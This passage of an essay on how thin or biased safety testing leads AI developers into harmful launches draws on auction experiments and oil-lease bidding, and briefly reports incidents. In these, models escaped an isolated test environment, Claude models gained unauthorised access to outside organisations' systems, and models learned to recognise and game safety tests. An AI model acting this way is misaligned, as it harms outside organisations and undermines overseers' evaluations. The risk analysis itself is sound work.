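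The direction of the errors also depended on the method. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst ones, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method of Jones and colleagues. Two developers with the same small test set could therefore differ in whether they usually underestimate the danger, because they analyse it differently.

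These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, but attackers adapt. The researchers also checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and going from thousands of tests to billions of queries is about a millionfold increase.

At still lower rates, a method can fail the way a developer with 50 tests does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with only one to four layers. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

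Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten events in a row. It often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. They suggest that someone auditing a model for catastrophic risk may prefer to overestimate.

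Such methods make the number of tests an imperfect guide to how noisy a developer's estimate is. A small developer that used importance sampling could learn as much from 500 samples as a rival learned from several thousand ordinary ones. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models, and staff able to apply it. The evidence so far comes from small or older models, and Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not long tasks in which a model acts by itself.

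### Hazards nobody looked for

All of this assumes the developer is testing for the right failure. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide to weighing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The rule of three helps only with the number of patients.

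Suppose a model has ten kinds of dangerous failure, each occurring in 0.1% of uses, for a total of 1%. A developer that tests for all ten will report 1% on average. A developer that tests for only four will report 0.4% on average, however often it runs the tests, because it counts the other six as absent. This error is a bias, so it doesn't average out over many launches.

Search is one-sided because developers normally investigate a hazard they suspect and drop it if it isn't there, but have nothing to investigate when they overlook a real one. Anthropic's staff survey contained a mild version of this asymmetry, since the company followed up with the respondents whose answers implied higher risk. A developer with fewer staff has fewer people to think of possible hazards and fewer specialists who would recognise one in a field such as biology.

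Bias affects the ranking even without extra noise. In a group of five with equal noise, a developer whose estimates are one unit too optimistic on average will be the most optimistic 49% of the time, instead of 20%. If that developer also has σ = 3, this rises to 50%, compared with 37% for noise alone. At that noise level, a two-unit bias gives 62%, which symmetric noise without bias cannot produce. Bias also makes a wrong launch more likely. For V* = −2 and one developer with σ = 3, a one-unit bias in that developer's estimate raises the chance from 32% to 42%.

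A developer could avoid the bias by treating untested hazards as unknown instead of absent. It would then have to estimate them from something else, such as its prior or other developers' findings.

A series of searches at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the number of known incidents can depend on where a company looks. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

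That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. Anthropic came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had published its February risk report on that model without knowing about it.

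The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity, so its count may now be close to complete for the transcripts it covered. But the review began only after a competitor's disclosure, and the fourth incident was discovered because an outside evaluator was due to receive transcripts. A developer with fewer staff and no outside evaluator might have gone on believing that no incidents had occurred.

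### Stopping after a few reassuring results

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) examined what people do when they can decide how much evidence to collect. The psychologists gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others had to discover them by clicking on two buttons, each of which produced a random outcome. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

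The students who clicked stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across the two buttons. On average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability, and they then chose as if that outcome mattered little.

One of the problems resembles a launch decision. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had clicked to sample outcomes. In the clicking group, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its 10% chance implied took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did.

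Hertwig and colleagues identified two possible causes. Small samples tend to contain too few rare events, for the reason described above, and people also gave more weight to their latest draws, which seldom included a rare event. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that almost all of the effect came from the samples. They reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment with 46 students, also asking them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97, even though the samples were misleading.

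Later evidence mostly supports this view. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference in choices between people who read the odds and people who sampled, but some of the difference remained even when sampling error was almost absent.

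The accuracy of the students' estimates is a reason for concern about AI developers, because a team can interpret its results carefully and still be too optimistic if it stops testing too soon. The students stopped early even though further draws took only time, while a developer also has to pay for its tests and may want to launch quickly. However, the students were playing for small sums, their "rare" events had probabilities of up to 20%, and a developer can employ a statistician who knows the rule of three. The experiments show that people readily stop too early, but they don't show how often professional safety teams do.

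### Errors that more tests do not remove

More tests reduce noise and make a developer less likely to miss a rare failure by chance. They don't correct errors built into the tests, such as the bias from English-only requests in the earlier example.

The bell-curve method that Jones and colleagues used for comparison had an error of this kind. In one set of forecasts of how often requests would exceed a given level of danger, its typical error rose from a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test requests to about 11,000 with 1,000. The error of the method based on the most dangerous requests fell slightly, from a factor of about seven to about six.

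Testing only one wording of a request can also mislead. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous of 25 rephrasings. A developer could test the original wording thousands of times without learning that another wording was so much riskier.

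Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months.

A test's built-in errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have overestimated this risk.

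The rule of three can't detect such errors either, because it bounds only the failure rate under test conditions. If the tests miss half of the failures that would occur in real use, the real failure rate could be as high as 2% after 300 tests without a failure, rather than 1%. If they miss nine tenths, it could be as high as 10%. A large developer with flawed tests can therefore be as wrong as a small one while being more confident in its estimate.

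## Would a rational developer correct for thin evidence?

So far we have assumed that every developer takes its own estimate at face value. A rational developer would know that a few tests can give a very reassuring result by luck, and would trust such a result less. If every developer corrected for its own noise this way, the noisiest might no longer be the most optimistic.

A developer can correct for thin evidence by moving its estimate towards its prior, or by considering what it would mean if no other developer were willing to launch. Both corrections help under some conditions, but neither removes the problem in general.

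### Moving an estimate towards the prior

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, for the same reason that a winning bidder tends to overpay. If three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of one, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

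The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often chosen on merit. But Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to a faulty simulation showed that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. The shortfall is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they are two units apart.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, using Bayes' rule, before choosing. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose a developer's prior for V* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Its corrected estimate, a standard result that *Derivations and Conjugate Priors (average ratings)* works out, is

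μ + (x − μ) × 1/(1 + σ²/τ²).

The last factor is the weight the developer gives its own evidence. With τ = 1, the weight is 1/2 for a well-informed developer (σ = 1) and 1/10 for a noisy one (σ = 3). If both have a prior mean of zero and an estimate of +2, the first corrects its estimate to +1 and the second to +0.2.

After correction, the well-informed developer holds the more extreme views over many launches. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the noisy developer's. Before correction, the figures were 1.4 and 3.2. Shrinkage had the same effect on Gelman and Price's counties, making the well-sampled ones the most likely to appear at the top.

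A reader's comment on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how this can change a decision. In the reader's example, one box holds exactly 50 coins and nine others have unreliable labels, each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of the nine labels is 60, but each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who took the labels at face value would pick the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

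Shrinkage changed the choice there because some labels were noisier than others. If all options have the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage lowers the highest estimate without changing which option ranks first. Similarly, a developer can correct its estimate and still make the same launch decision.

### One harmful launch, three priors

Take a launch with V* = −2 and a developer that launches whenever its corrected estimate is above zero. With τ = 1, its chance of launching depends on its prior mean as follows:

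| Prior mean | Well-informed developer (σ = 1) | Noisy developer (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 25% |
| +1 | 16% | 99% |

With a prior mean of zero, correcting for thin evidence moves the developer's estimate towards zero but never changes its sign. The developer therefore becomes less confident but launches just as often as under the naive rule.

With a prior mean of −1, the correction makes the noisy developer more cautious, as one would hope. The well-informed developer launches only if its estimate x is above +1, and the noisy one only if x is above +9, which almost never happens. But with a prior mean of +1, the noisy developer launches unless x is below −9. In general, a developer launches when x exceeds −μσ²/τ², so more noise increases the effect of its prior, which largely determines the decision when evidence is thin.

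The last row is an extreme case. If +1 is the average value of a launch and the spread is one unit, a launch as bad as −2 is very rare, but about 16% of possible launches would still be harmful. The noisy developer would go ahead with nearly all of these harmful launches, and the well-informed developer with about two thirds, mostly the milder ones. The noisy developer is still acting rationally, because its tests are too weak to overturn a favourable prior, but it would make almost the same decisions without any tests.

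Shrinkage also works on counts of failures. In the earlier example, a launch was worth making only if the failure rate was below 0.5%, and the true rate was 1%. A developer with 50 tests launched 61% of the time because it found no failures. Suppose it now adds a prior equivalent to 100 earlier tests with one failure. After 50 clean tests, its corrected rate is one in 150, or 0.67%, so it doesn't launch. It would need more than 100 clean tests to do so. A rival with 1,000 tests and the same prior still launches if it finds four failures or fewer, which happens about 3% of the time.

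Suppose both developers expect a rate of 0.4% rather than 1%, and are just as confident in it. The developer with 50 tests now launches after a clean result, so its chance of a wrong launch goes from zero back to 61%. For the developer with 1,000 tests, the chance rises only from 3% to 7%. Neither developer could easily defend one prior over the other, but this modest difference matters far more to the one with fewer tests.

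### Who is the most optimistic after correcting?

Suppose all five developers share a prior with mean zero and τ = 1, and all correct for their own noise. Four have σ = 1 and one has σ = 3. Without correction, the noisy developer was more optimistic than any given rival half the time and the most optimistic of the five 37% of the time, whatever the value of V*. With correction, the true value matters:

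| True value of the launch | Noisy developer more optimistic than a given rival | Noisy developer the most optimistic of five |
|---|---|---|
| V* = −2 | 91% | 74% |
| V* = −1 | 75% | 41% |
| V* = 0 | 50% | 13% |
| V* = +1 | 25% | 2% |
| V* = +2 | 9% | 0.1% |

When V* = −2, the well-informed developers' tests usually show that the launch is bad, and their corrected estimates average −1. The noisy developer gives its tests little weight, so its estimate stays near the prior, at −0.2 on average. When V* = +2, its estimate again stays near zero, while its rivals' estimates average +1. Correction therefore makes the noisy developer more optimistic than its rivals when the truth is worse than the prior, and less optimistic when the truth is better. The effect depends on the distance from the prior mean. With a prior mean of +1, a launch with V* = −2 is three units worse than expected, and the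 noisy developer is more optimistic than a given rival 98% of the time.

Averaged over all launches, the noisy developer is the most optimistic exactly 20% of the time, which is an equal share, so in that sense the objection succeeds. This result depends on how much launches vary. If τ = 3, developers shrink their estimates less, and the noisy one is the most optimistic about 32% of the time. An average over all launches also includes many good ones, where being the most optimistic does no harm. Among harmful launches alone, the noisy developer is the most optimistic about 35% of the time, almost as often as without correction. For launches with V* below about −0.9, correction makes the noisy developer more likely to hold the highest estimate.

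After the correction, the noisy developer is only mildly optimistic. At V* = −2 its corrected estimate is usually just below zero, so it holds back three times out of four, as it did under the naive rule. The group's chance of a wrong launch is still 32%. A small push in favour of launching would change many of the noisy developer's decisions.

### Reasoning as if one's own decision were decisive

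Shrinkage corrects for the noise in a developer's own estimate, but it does not account for other developers who could also launch. Bostrom and colleagues describe a further correction, taken from auctions. A rational bidder works out what the item would be worth if its own bid were the highest, and bids less as a result. A developer can similarly ask what the launch would be worth if every other developer had decided against it. Its decision changes the outcome only in that case, because if someone else launches, the capability is released anyway.

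The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this reasoning to argue that the naive rule isn't rational when everyone has the same aim. It applies a result about juries from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). If a conviction must be unanimous, a single juror can prevent it. In the same way, a harmful launch goes ahead unless every developer holds back. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity may protect innocent defendants less than people suppose, because a strategic juror takes into account what the other votes imply.

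In the post's model, a launch is equally likely to be good or bad. Each developer gets an independent signal, which is right with a fixed probability, say 75%. Suppose one of five developers has a good signal and the other four follow theirs. Its choice matters only if the other four all hold back, which means that all four had bad signals. One good signal against four bad ones leaves about a 4% chance that the launch is good, so it should hold back too.

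But if every developer reasons this way, nobody launches, whatever their signal, and developers learn nothing from a rival's restraint. A developer with a good signal would then be right to trust it and launch. Neither always holding back nor launching on a good signal is stable, because developers have a reason to abandon either rule once everyone follows it.

The stable outcome lies in between, with developers that have a good signal launching only some of the time. A rival's restraint is then weak evidence, just enough to leave a developer with a good signal indifferent between launching and holding back. For five developers with 75% accuracy, the post's formula puts the probability at 43%, and the results are as follows:

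| How the five developers decide | A harmful launch goes ahead | A good launch fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each reasons as if it were decisive | 43% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

As the number of developers grows, the chance of a harmful launch now levels off at about 42% instead of approaching 100%, so the post is right that rational actors escape the worst form of the curse. But averaged over good and bad launches, the five developers are still wrong 29% of the time, slightly more than the 25% they would get if any one of them decided for everybody. Each developer has worked out what its rivals' signals would have to be but hasn't seen them.

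These rates also depend on how the developers weigh the two kinds of mistake. If they treat a harmful launch as a little over twice as bad as a missed good one, the five make a harmful launch 14% of the time and miss a good one 63% of the time.

Developers who have numerical estimates, rather than just good or bad signals, can set a higher threshold for going ahead instead of randomising. For actors with σ = 1 and a prior with mean zero and τ = 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best common threshold for x is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. For a launch with V* = −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. The drawback is that the four actors also miss a launch with V* = +1 about 6% of the time, whereas they would almost never miss it under the naive rule.

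Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when all actors follow the best common strategy, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Developers with the same aim would therefore need no enforcement to keep to it. But the proof assumes that all actors are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, so it does not cover one poorly informed developer among several well-informed ones.

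### Why a noisier developer needs a higher threshold

If two developers' estimates are each one of their own standard deviations above zero, the well-informed developer has x = +1 and the noisy one has x = +3. With the usual prior (mean zero, τ = 1), shrinkage corrects these estimates to +0.5 and +0.3, so both developers would launch.

Now suppose each developer learns that a well-informed rival, following the naive rule, has held back. The well-informed developer's estimate falls to +0.06, so it would still launch, but only barely. The noisy developer's estimate falls much further, to −0.31, because it had learned little from its own tests and was still very unsure of V*.

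The best thresholds reflect this. For two well-informed developers, they are 0.54 each. If one has σ = 3 instead, the pair with the best average result is almost zero for the well-informed developer and about 7.7 for the noisy one. The noisy developer's estimate would exceed 7.7 in fewer than one launch in a hundred, so it should nearly always leave the decision to its rival, which can decide almost as if it were alone. In the group of five, if the four well-informed developers use their own best threshold of 1, the noisy one should launch only if its estimate is above about 12.

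Using the same threshold for every developer is far too lenient for the noisy one. With a threshold of 1, a well-informed developer would go ahead with a launch with V* = −2 about 0.1% of the time, compared with 16% for the noisy one.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) found a similar result for elections in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In their example, a new policy is good if its cost is low and bad if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. The uninformed voters do best to abstain, even though they think the policy is probably bad. If they all voted against it, one of their votes could decide the result only when somebody had voted in favour, and only informed voters who know that the cost is low would do that. Each uninformed voter would then do better to vote for the policy, but if they all did so, they could outvote the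 people who know the cost.

Holding back is like abstaining for a developer, because better-informed rivals can still launch. The comparison fails if the noisy developer is the only one able to release the capability, because holding back then decides the outcome.

Elections also give poorly informed people some reason to vote. *Information and Voting* models voters whose information varies continuously in quality, and finds that some should vote even though many others know more, because an election pools what everyone knows. Separate launch decisions pool very little information. Unlike a noisy vote, which is one of many, a noisy developer's launch overrides every developer that held back. Its evidence would add little even if it were fully pooled. If a well-informed developer could combine a σ = 3 rival's estimate with its own, the average value of its decisions would rise by less than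 3%.

### What both corrections require

To correct for thin evidence, a developer has to know its own σ. Suppose a developer has a prior mean of −1 and a σ of 3, but believes its σ is 1. It gives its evidence a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/10, and launches when x is above +1 instead of +9. For V* = −2, its chance of launching rises from 0.01% to 16%. The correction is therefore least reliable for a developer that doesn't realise how thin its evidence is. This mistake is easy to make because the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width when a small set of tests is clean, and a developer can't measure the noise from hazards it never thought of. Shrinkage also treats all error as random, so a biased test still misleads a developer even if it has counted its tests correctly.

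The correction also needs a sound prior, and informed people disagree widely about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question was about AI in general, not a single launch, but two developers drawn from that population could easily start with priors on opposite sides of zero. With σ = 3, that difference would determine most of their decisions.

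Asking AI models for a prior would produce more agreement. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and training choices, so developers that adopted the models' answer would share a prior, but not necessarily a better one. Developers could also base a prior on past launches, but most involved weaker models, and a good record with those may not carry over to a model with a new dangerous capability.

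Reasoning as if one's decision were decisive requires still more. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the actors' errors are independent and that every actor knows how many others there are, how noisy their estimates are, what prior they hold and which strategy they follow. They doubt that people could usually reason this way in practice. A developer must also know why its rivals haven't launched. Their restraint is evidence of danger if they have tested the same capability and decided against releasing it, but not if they haven't built it yet or are waiting for a better commercial moment.

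Finally, both corrections assume that every developer wants what is best for everyone. Suppose instead that a developer gains half a unit privately from launching, and that its prior mean is zero. It will launch whenever its corrected estimate is above −0.5, which means x above −1 for a well-informed developer and above −5 for a noisy one. For a launch with V* = −2, the well-informed developer has a 16% chance of launching and the noisy one has an 84% chance. Under the naive rule with the same private gain, those chances would be 7% and 31%. Correcting for noise makes this harmful launch more likely because it brings the noisy developer's estimate so close to zero that a small private gain outweighs it.

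A private gain also undermines the reasoning about being decisive. A developer can ignore the cases in which someone else launches only if its own choice makes no difference in them, but the choice does make a difference if the developer would earn money or prestige from its own release.

Fear of a rival can have a similar effect even on a developer with no interest in profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). If a developer believes it is safer than its rival, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the lower its threshold for launching, because it wants to launch first. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, though it results from distrust of a competitor, not from errors in estimating V*. Such a developer has a reason to launch sooner when its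 rival's evidence is thin, even if its own is no better.

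## Do poorly informed actors hold back in practice?

Offshore oil leases provide some of the best field evidence on whether poorly informed actors correct for how little they know. Some companies bidding for these leases knew much more than others about what lay under the seabed, and government records show which companies these were, what each company bid and how much oil the winner found. The less-informed companies mostly did correct for knowing less, but newcomers to laboratory auctions mostly don't, and neither do most people in experiments where any member of a group can impose a risk on all of it.

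### Leases next to a discovery

*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) examines US government sales of 114 tracts off Louisiana and Texas between 1959 and 1969. The tracts lay next to known oil or gas deposits and adjoined earlier federal leases. Each company submitted a sealed bid, and the highest bidder paid what it had bid.

A company that already held a neighbouring tract had drilled there. Since a deposit often extends under both tracts, its wells gave it good evidence about the one for sale. Outside companies had to rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe next door. In the model's terms, the neighbours had a small σ and the outsiders a large one, while the tract's value was roughly the same for everyone.

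Neighbours bid on 95 of the 114 tracts (83%) and won 62% of those. Outsiders bid on 79 tracts. The neighbours' bids rose with the profit a tract later yielded, but the outsiders' bids had no clear relationship to it.

An outsider that took its surveys at face value would have done badly, because it would have won mainly when the neighbour knew the tract was poor. But the outsiders broke even on average. Hendricks and Porter conclude that the outsiders allowed for their disadvantage by bidding conservatively. They also considered whether the outsiders bid low only because extraction would cost them more. If so, the outsiders' bids should still have risen and fallen with the tracts' value, but they didn't.

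The outsiders had a good reason not to withdraw completely. If they had never bid, a neighbour could have offered the minimum price for every good tract, and an outsider could then have made money by bidding slightly more. In theory, outsiders should bid just often enough and high enough to make no profit on average. Companies can get close to this without solving the equations, and Hendricks and Porter think it plausible that well-financed companies with experience of these auctions would.

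### When every informed company stayed out

No neighbour bid on the other 19 tracts, and the outsiders who won them lost money on average. The average profit on these tracts was statistically indistinguishable from zero even before subtracting the winning bids.

The neighbours probably chose not to bid. Of the 114 tracts, 74 had more than one neighbouring company, but fewer than 20 received bids from more than one neighbour. This suggests that neighbours agreed among themselves whether a tract was worth a serious bid. When none of them bid, the best-informed companies had probably looked at the tract and rejected it.

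These losses don't prove that the outsiders made a mistake. The bids were sealed, so outsiders didn't know in advance which tracts the neighbours would avoid. They made money on the 36 tracts they won where a neighbour had also bid, which offset their losses on the 19 where no neighbour had. The theory predicts this pattern even for perfectly rational outsiders.

The same thing happens in the model of five developers, one with σ = 3 and four with σ = 1. If the values of possible launches have mean zero and standard deviation one, and everyone follows the naive rule, the launches the noisy developer favours are worth +0.25 on average. Those it favours but all four rivals reject are worth about −1.0 on average, and about 95% of them are harmful.

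With AI launches, however, gains elsewhere don't offset these losses. An outsider that won a good tract kept the profit, but a noisy developer adds little by going ahead with a good launch, because it would usually have happened anyway. The noisy developer's decision matters mainly when the others hold back, which is when the outsiders lost money. A policy that broke even for an oil company could therefore do considerable harm if a developer followed it.

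### Even experienced companies corrected imperfectly

Hendricks and Porter's outsiders were comparing themselves with companies that clearly knew more. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studies leases in areas where the companies were about equally well informed, because nobody had drilled there. Typically, six companies shared the cost of a $12 million seismic survey covering about 50 tracts. They interpreted the same data quite differently and became interested in different tracts.

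The companies were aware of the winner's curse. They bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and long experience had taught them to bid less aggressively on tracts with more than six potential bidders. But on tracts with six or fewer, there was evidence that they still overestimated the value and bid too much.

Correcting also requires a company to know how many rivals it has. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) discusses earlier work on these sales, which found average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. One explanation is that most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies expected about that many and corrected for too few rivals. A developer that doesn't know about a rival working on the same capability would make the same mistake.

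### Inexperienced bidders

Newcomers often don't hold back at all. In a classroom experiment that Kagel describes, Bazerman and Samuelson asked MBA students to bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

The students knew roughly how noisy their estimates were but hardly used this knowledge when bidding. They also gave a 90% confidence interval for each estimate, and, other things being equal, those whose interval was a dollar wider bid only about three cents less. Winning bids were also higher when the winner was less certain of the value.

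This was a single lesson, with no feedback between auctions, so Kagel, Levin and their collaborators ran longer experiments with real losses. Each bidder started with some cash and received a private estimate of an item's value. Bidders also knew the largest possible error in that estimate, so they could avoid any loss by bidding the estimate minus that error. After each auction, they saw all the bids and estimates and the true value. Anyone who ran out of cash had to stop.

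| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Prediction for rational bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | +$1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | +$4.32 | +$7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | +$4.82 |

Although the inexperienced bidders had practised for two or three rounds without money, the winner made a profit in only 17% of their first nine auctions, and about 41% of the bidders eventually went bankrupt. Overbidding was too widespread to be explained by a few reckless people, since 59% of all bids were higher than the item would be worth, on average, to the bidder with the highest estimate.

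The second and third rows come from Kagel and Levin's *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986). Bidders who had learned to make money in small groups lost money in larger ones, where they bid more aggressively instead of more cautiously. Kagel concludes that the bidders had learned what worked in one setting without learning why.

The bidders could lose no more than their starting cash, which might make high bids rational, but Kagel gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the overbidding. Nearly all the bidders had enough cash for overbidding to be a bad strategy. The overbidding also persisted when Lind and Plott almost eliminated bankruptcies by letting people earn money in other auctions at the same time. Finally, limited losses should have made overbidding worse in small groups, but it was worse in large ones.

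The experiment in Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information* (1999) comes closer to the offshore leases. One bidder, the insider, knew exactly what the item was worth. The others had only noisy estimates, and everyone knew there was an insider. This knowledge didn't materially reduce the winner's curse among inexperienced bidders, though it should have been a strong warning. Very experienced bidders had largely overcome the curse, but insiders still earned much more than they did.

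Professional experience doesn't necessarily prevent the winner's curse either. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested whether students were a fair stand-in for professional bidders. The lowest offer won, as it does for building contracts, so the winner tended to be whoever had most underestimated the cost. This is closer to the case of AI developers, where the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to launch. According to Kagel, bidders from the commercial construction industry suffered from the winner's curse much as students did.

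Average results improved with experience partly because the worst bidders went bankrupt. Kagel and colleagues (1989) report in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* that average profits became positive only after these bankruptcies and after bidders had gained experience. Even then, a sizeable minority of bids were too high.

### Overrating oneself relative to rivals

The bidders in these auctions knew how accurate their estimates were. In many markets, people also have to judge how good they are compared with their competitors, and they often get this wrong. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment in which people chose whether to enter a contest. The outcome depended on skill in some rounds and on chance in others. Too many people entered when skill mattered, apparently because they overestimated how well they would do against the others.

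In later experiments, too many people entered contests with easy tasks and fewer entered contests with difficult ones, because people tend to think they are better than others at easy things and worse at hard things. Assessing catastrophic risk is hard, which might make a new developer modest about its ability to do it. But a short set of tests that a model passes easily could make assessing risk look simple.

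Overconfidence would weaken one of the corrections described earlier. A developer that believes its safety team is better than its rivals' can attribute their restraint to poor testing. It would then treat that restraint as weak evidence of danger, even if the rivals knew more than it did.

### When anyone can impose a risk

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions in which any one person can make a risky event happen for everybody. Such decisions are closer to an AI launch than an auction is, because the winner of an auction loses its own money. One of the paper's examples is the team that synthesised horsepox and published its genome, when other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon. In the study, as in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, everyone who could cause the event had the same goal but different information.

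Eight experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money.

When their own information made an event look only slightly better than the alternative, people often imposed it, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from an event that looked desirable. The tendency to impose was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

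In one of the games, one of two boxes contained a prize. The group opened box A unless somebody imposed box B. Each player received a private hint and decided how reliable a hint in favour of B had to be before acting on it. *Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025), a computer reconstruction of this game, approximates the players' choices with a simple formula. For a prize of one cent, the average player required a hint to be about 76% reliable. This threshold barely rose with the size of the group, whereas the best threshold rises steeply.

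The table below uses Baldava's formulas. The last two columns show how often someone wrongly imposes box B when the prize is in box A, if all the players use the same threshold.

| Players who can impose | Average threshold | Best threshold | Wrongly imposed, average threshold | Wrongly imposed, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% | 89% | 6% |

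In groups of three, the players were about as cautious as they should have been. They should have become more cautious when many others could also act, but they didn't. Raising the prize to a dollar increased the average threshold by about four percentage points, which made groups of three slightly too cautious but was far too little for groups of ten.

Players' thresholds also varied widely, and the least cautious players had the most influence because one player's decision was enough for an imposition. Allowing for this variation in Baldava's reconstruction raises the estimated chance of a wrong imposition in a group of ten from 45% to a little over half. Differences in caution can therefore harm a group, as can differences in noise.

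These results are somewhat encouraging for AI, since only a few developers can build frontier models. But a developer also has to know that the stakes are high, and one whose tests found nothing may not know this. The professionals were responding to scenarios, and the games involved small sums, so the effect could be quite different in size when a company's future depends on a launch.

### Do AI developers face the conditions that taught oil companies caution?

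The oil companies bore their own losses, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer, and it could exceed the developer's total assets.

Suppose a launch would earn a company $200 million but has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the company is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and the launch looks profitable. Limited losses did not explain overbidding in the laboratory well, but they could give a company a strong reason to accept a small chance of enormous harm. Its leaders may still care about the harm for its own sake, or dread being responsible for it, as many of Lewis and colleagues' participants did.

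Oil companies also learned from frequent failures. Between 1954 and 1969, the government sold tracts next to discoveries. Companies drilled 124 of these, and 38 produced nothing. The government also sold tracts in areas where nobody had drilled before, and almost half of those that companies drilled were unproductive. A company that bid too much would normally find out within a few years.

A developer facing a rare catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. If each launch has a 1% chance of disaster, a developer that makes 20 launches has an 82% chance of never seeing one. The developer and its investors could easily conclude that its judgement was sound. Bankruptcy removed the worst bidders from the laboratory, but the market would not remove a reckless developer that has been lucky so far, because it looks like a successful one. If the disaster does happen, the lesson may come too late to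 be useful.

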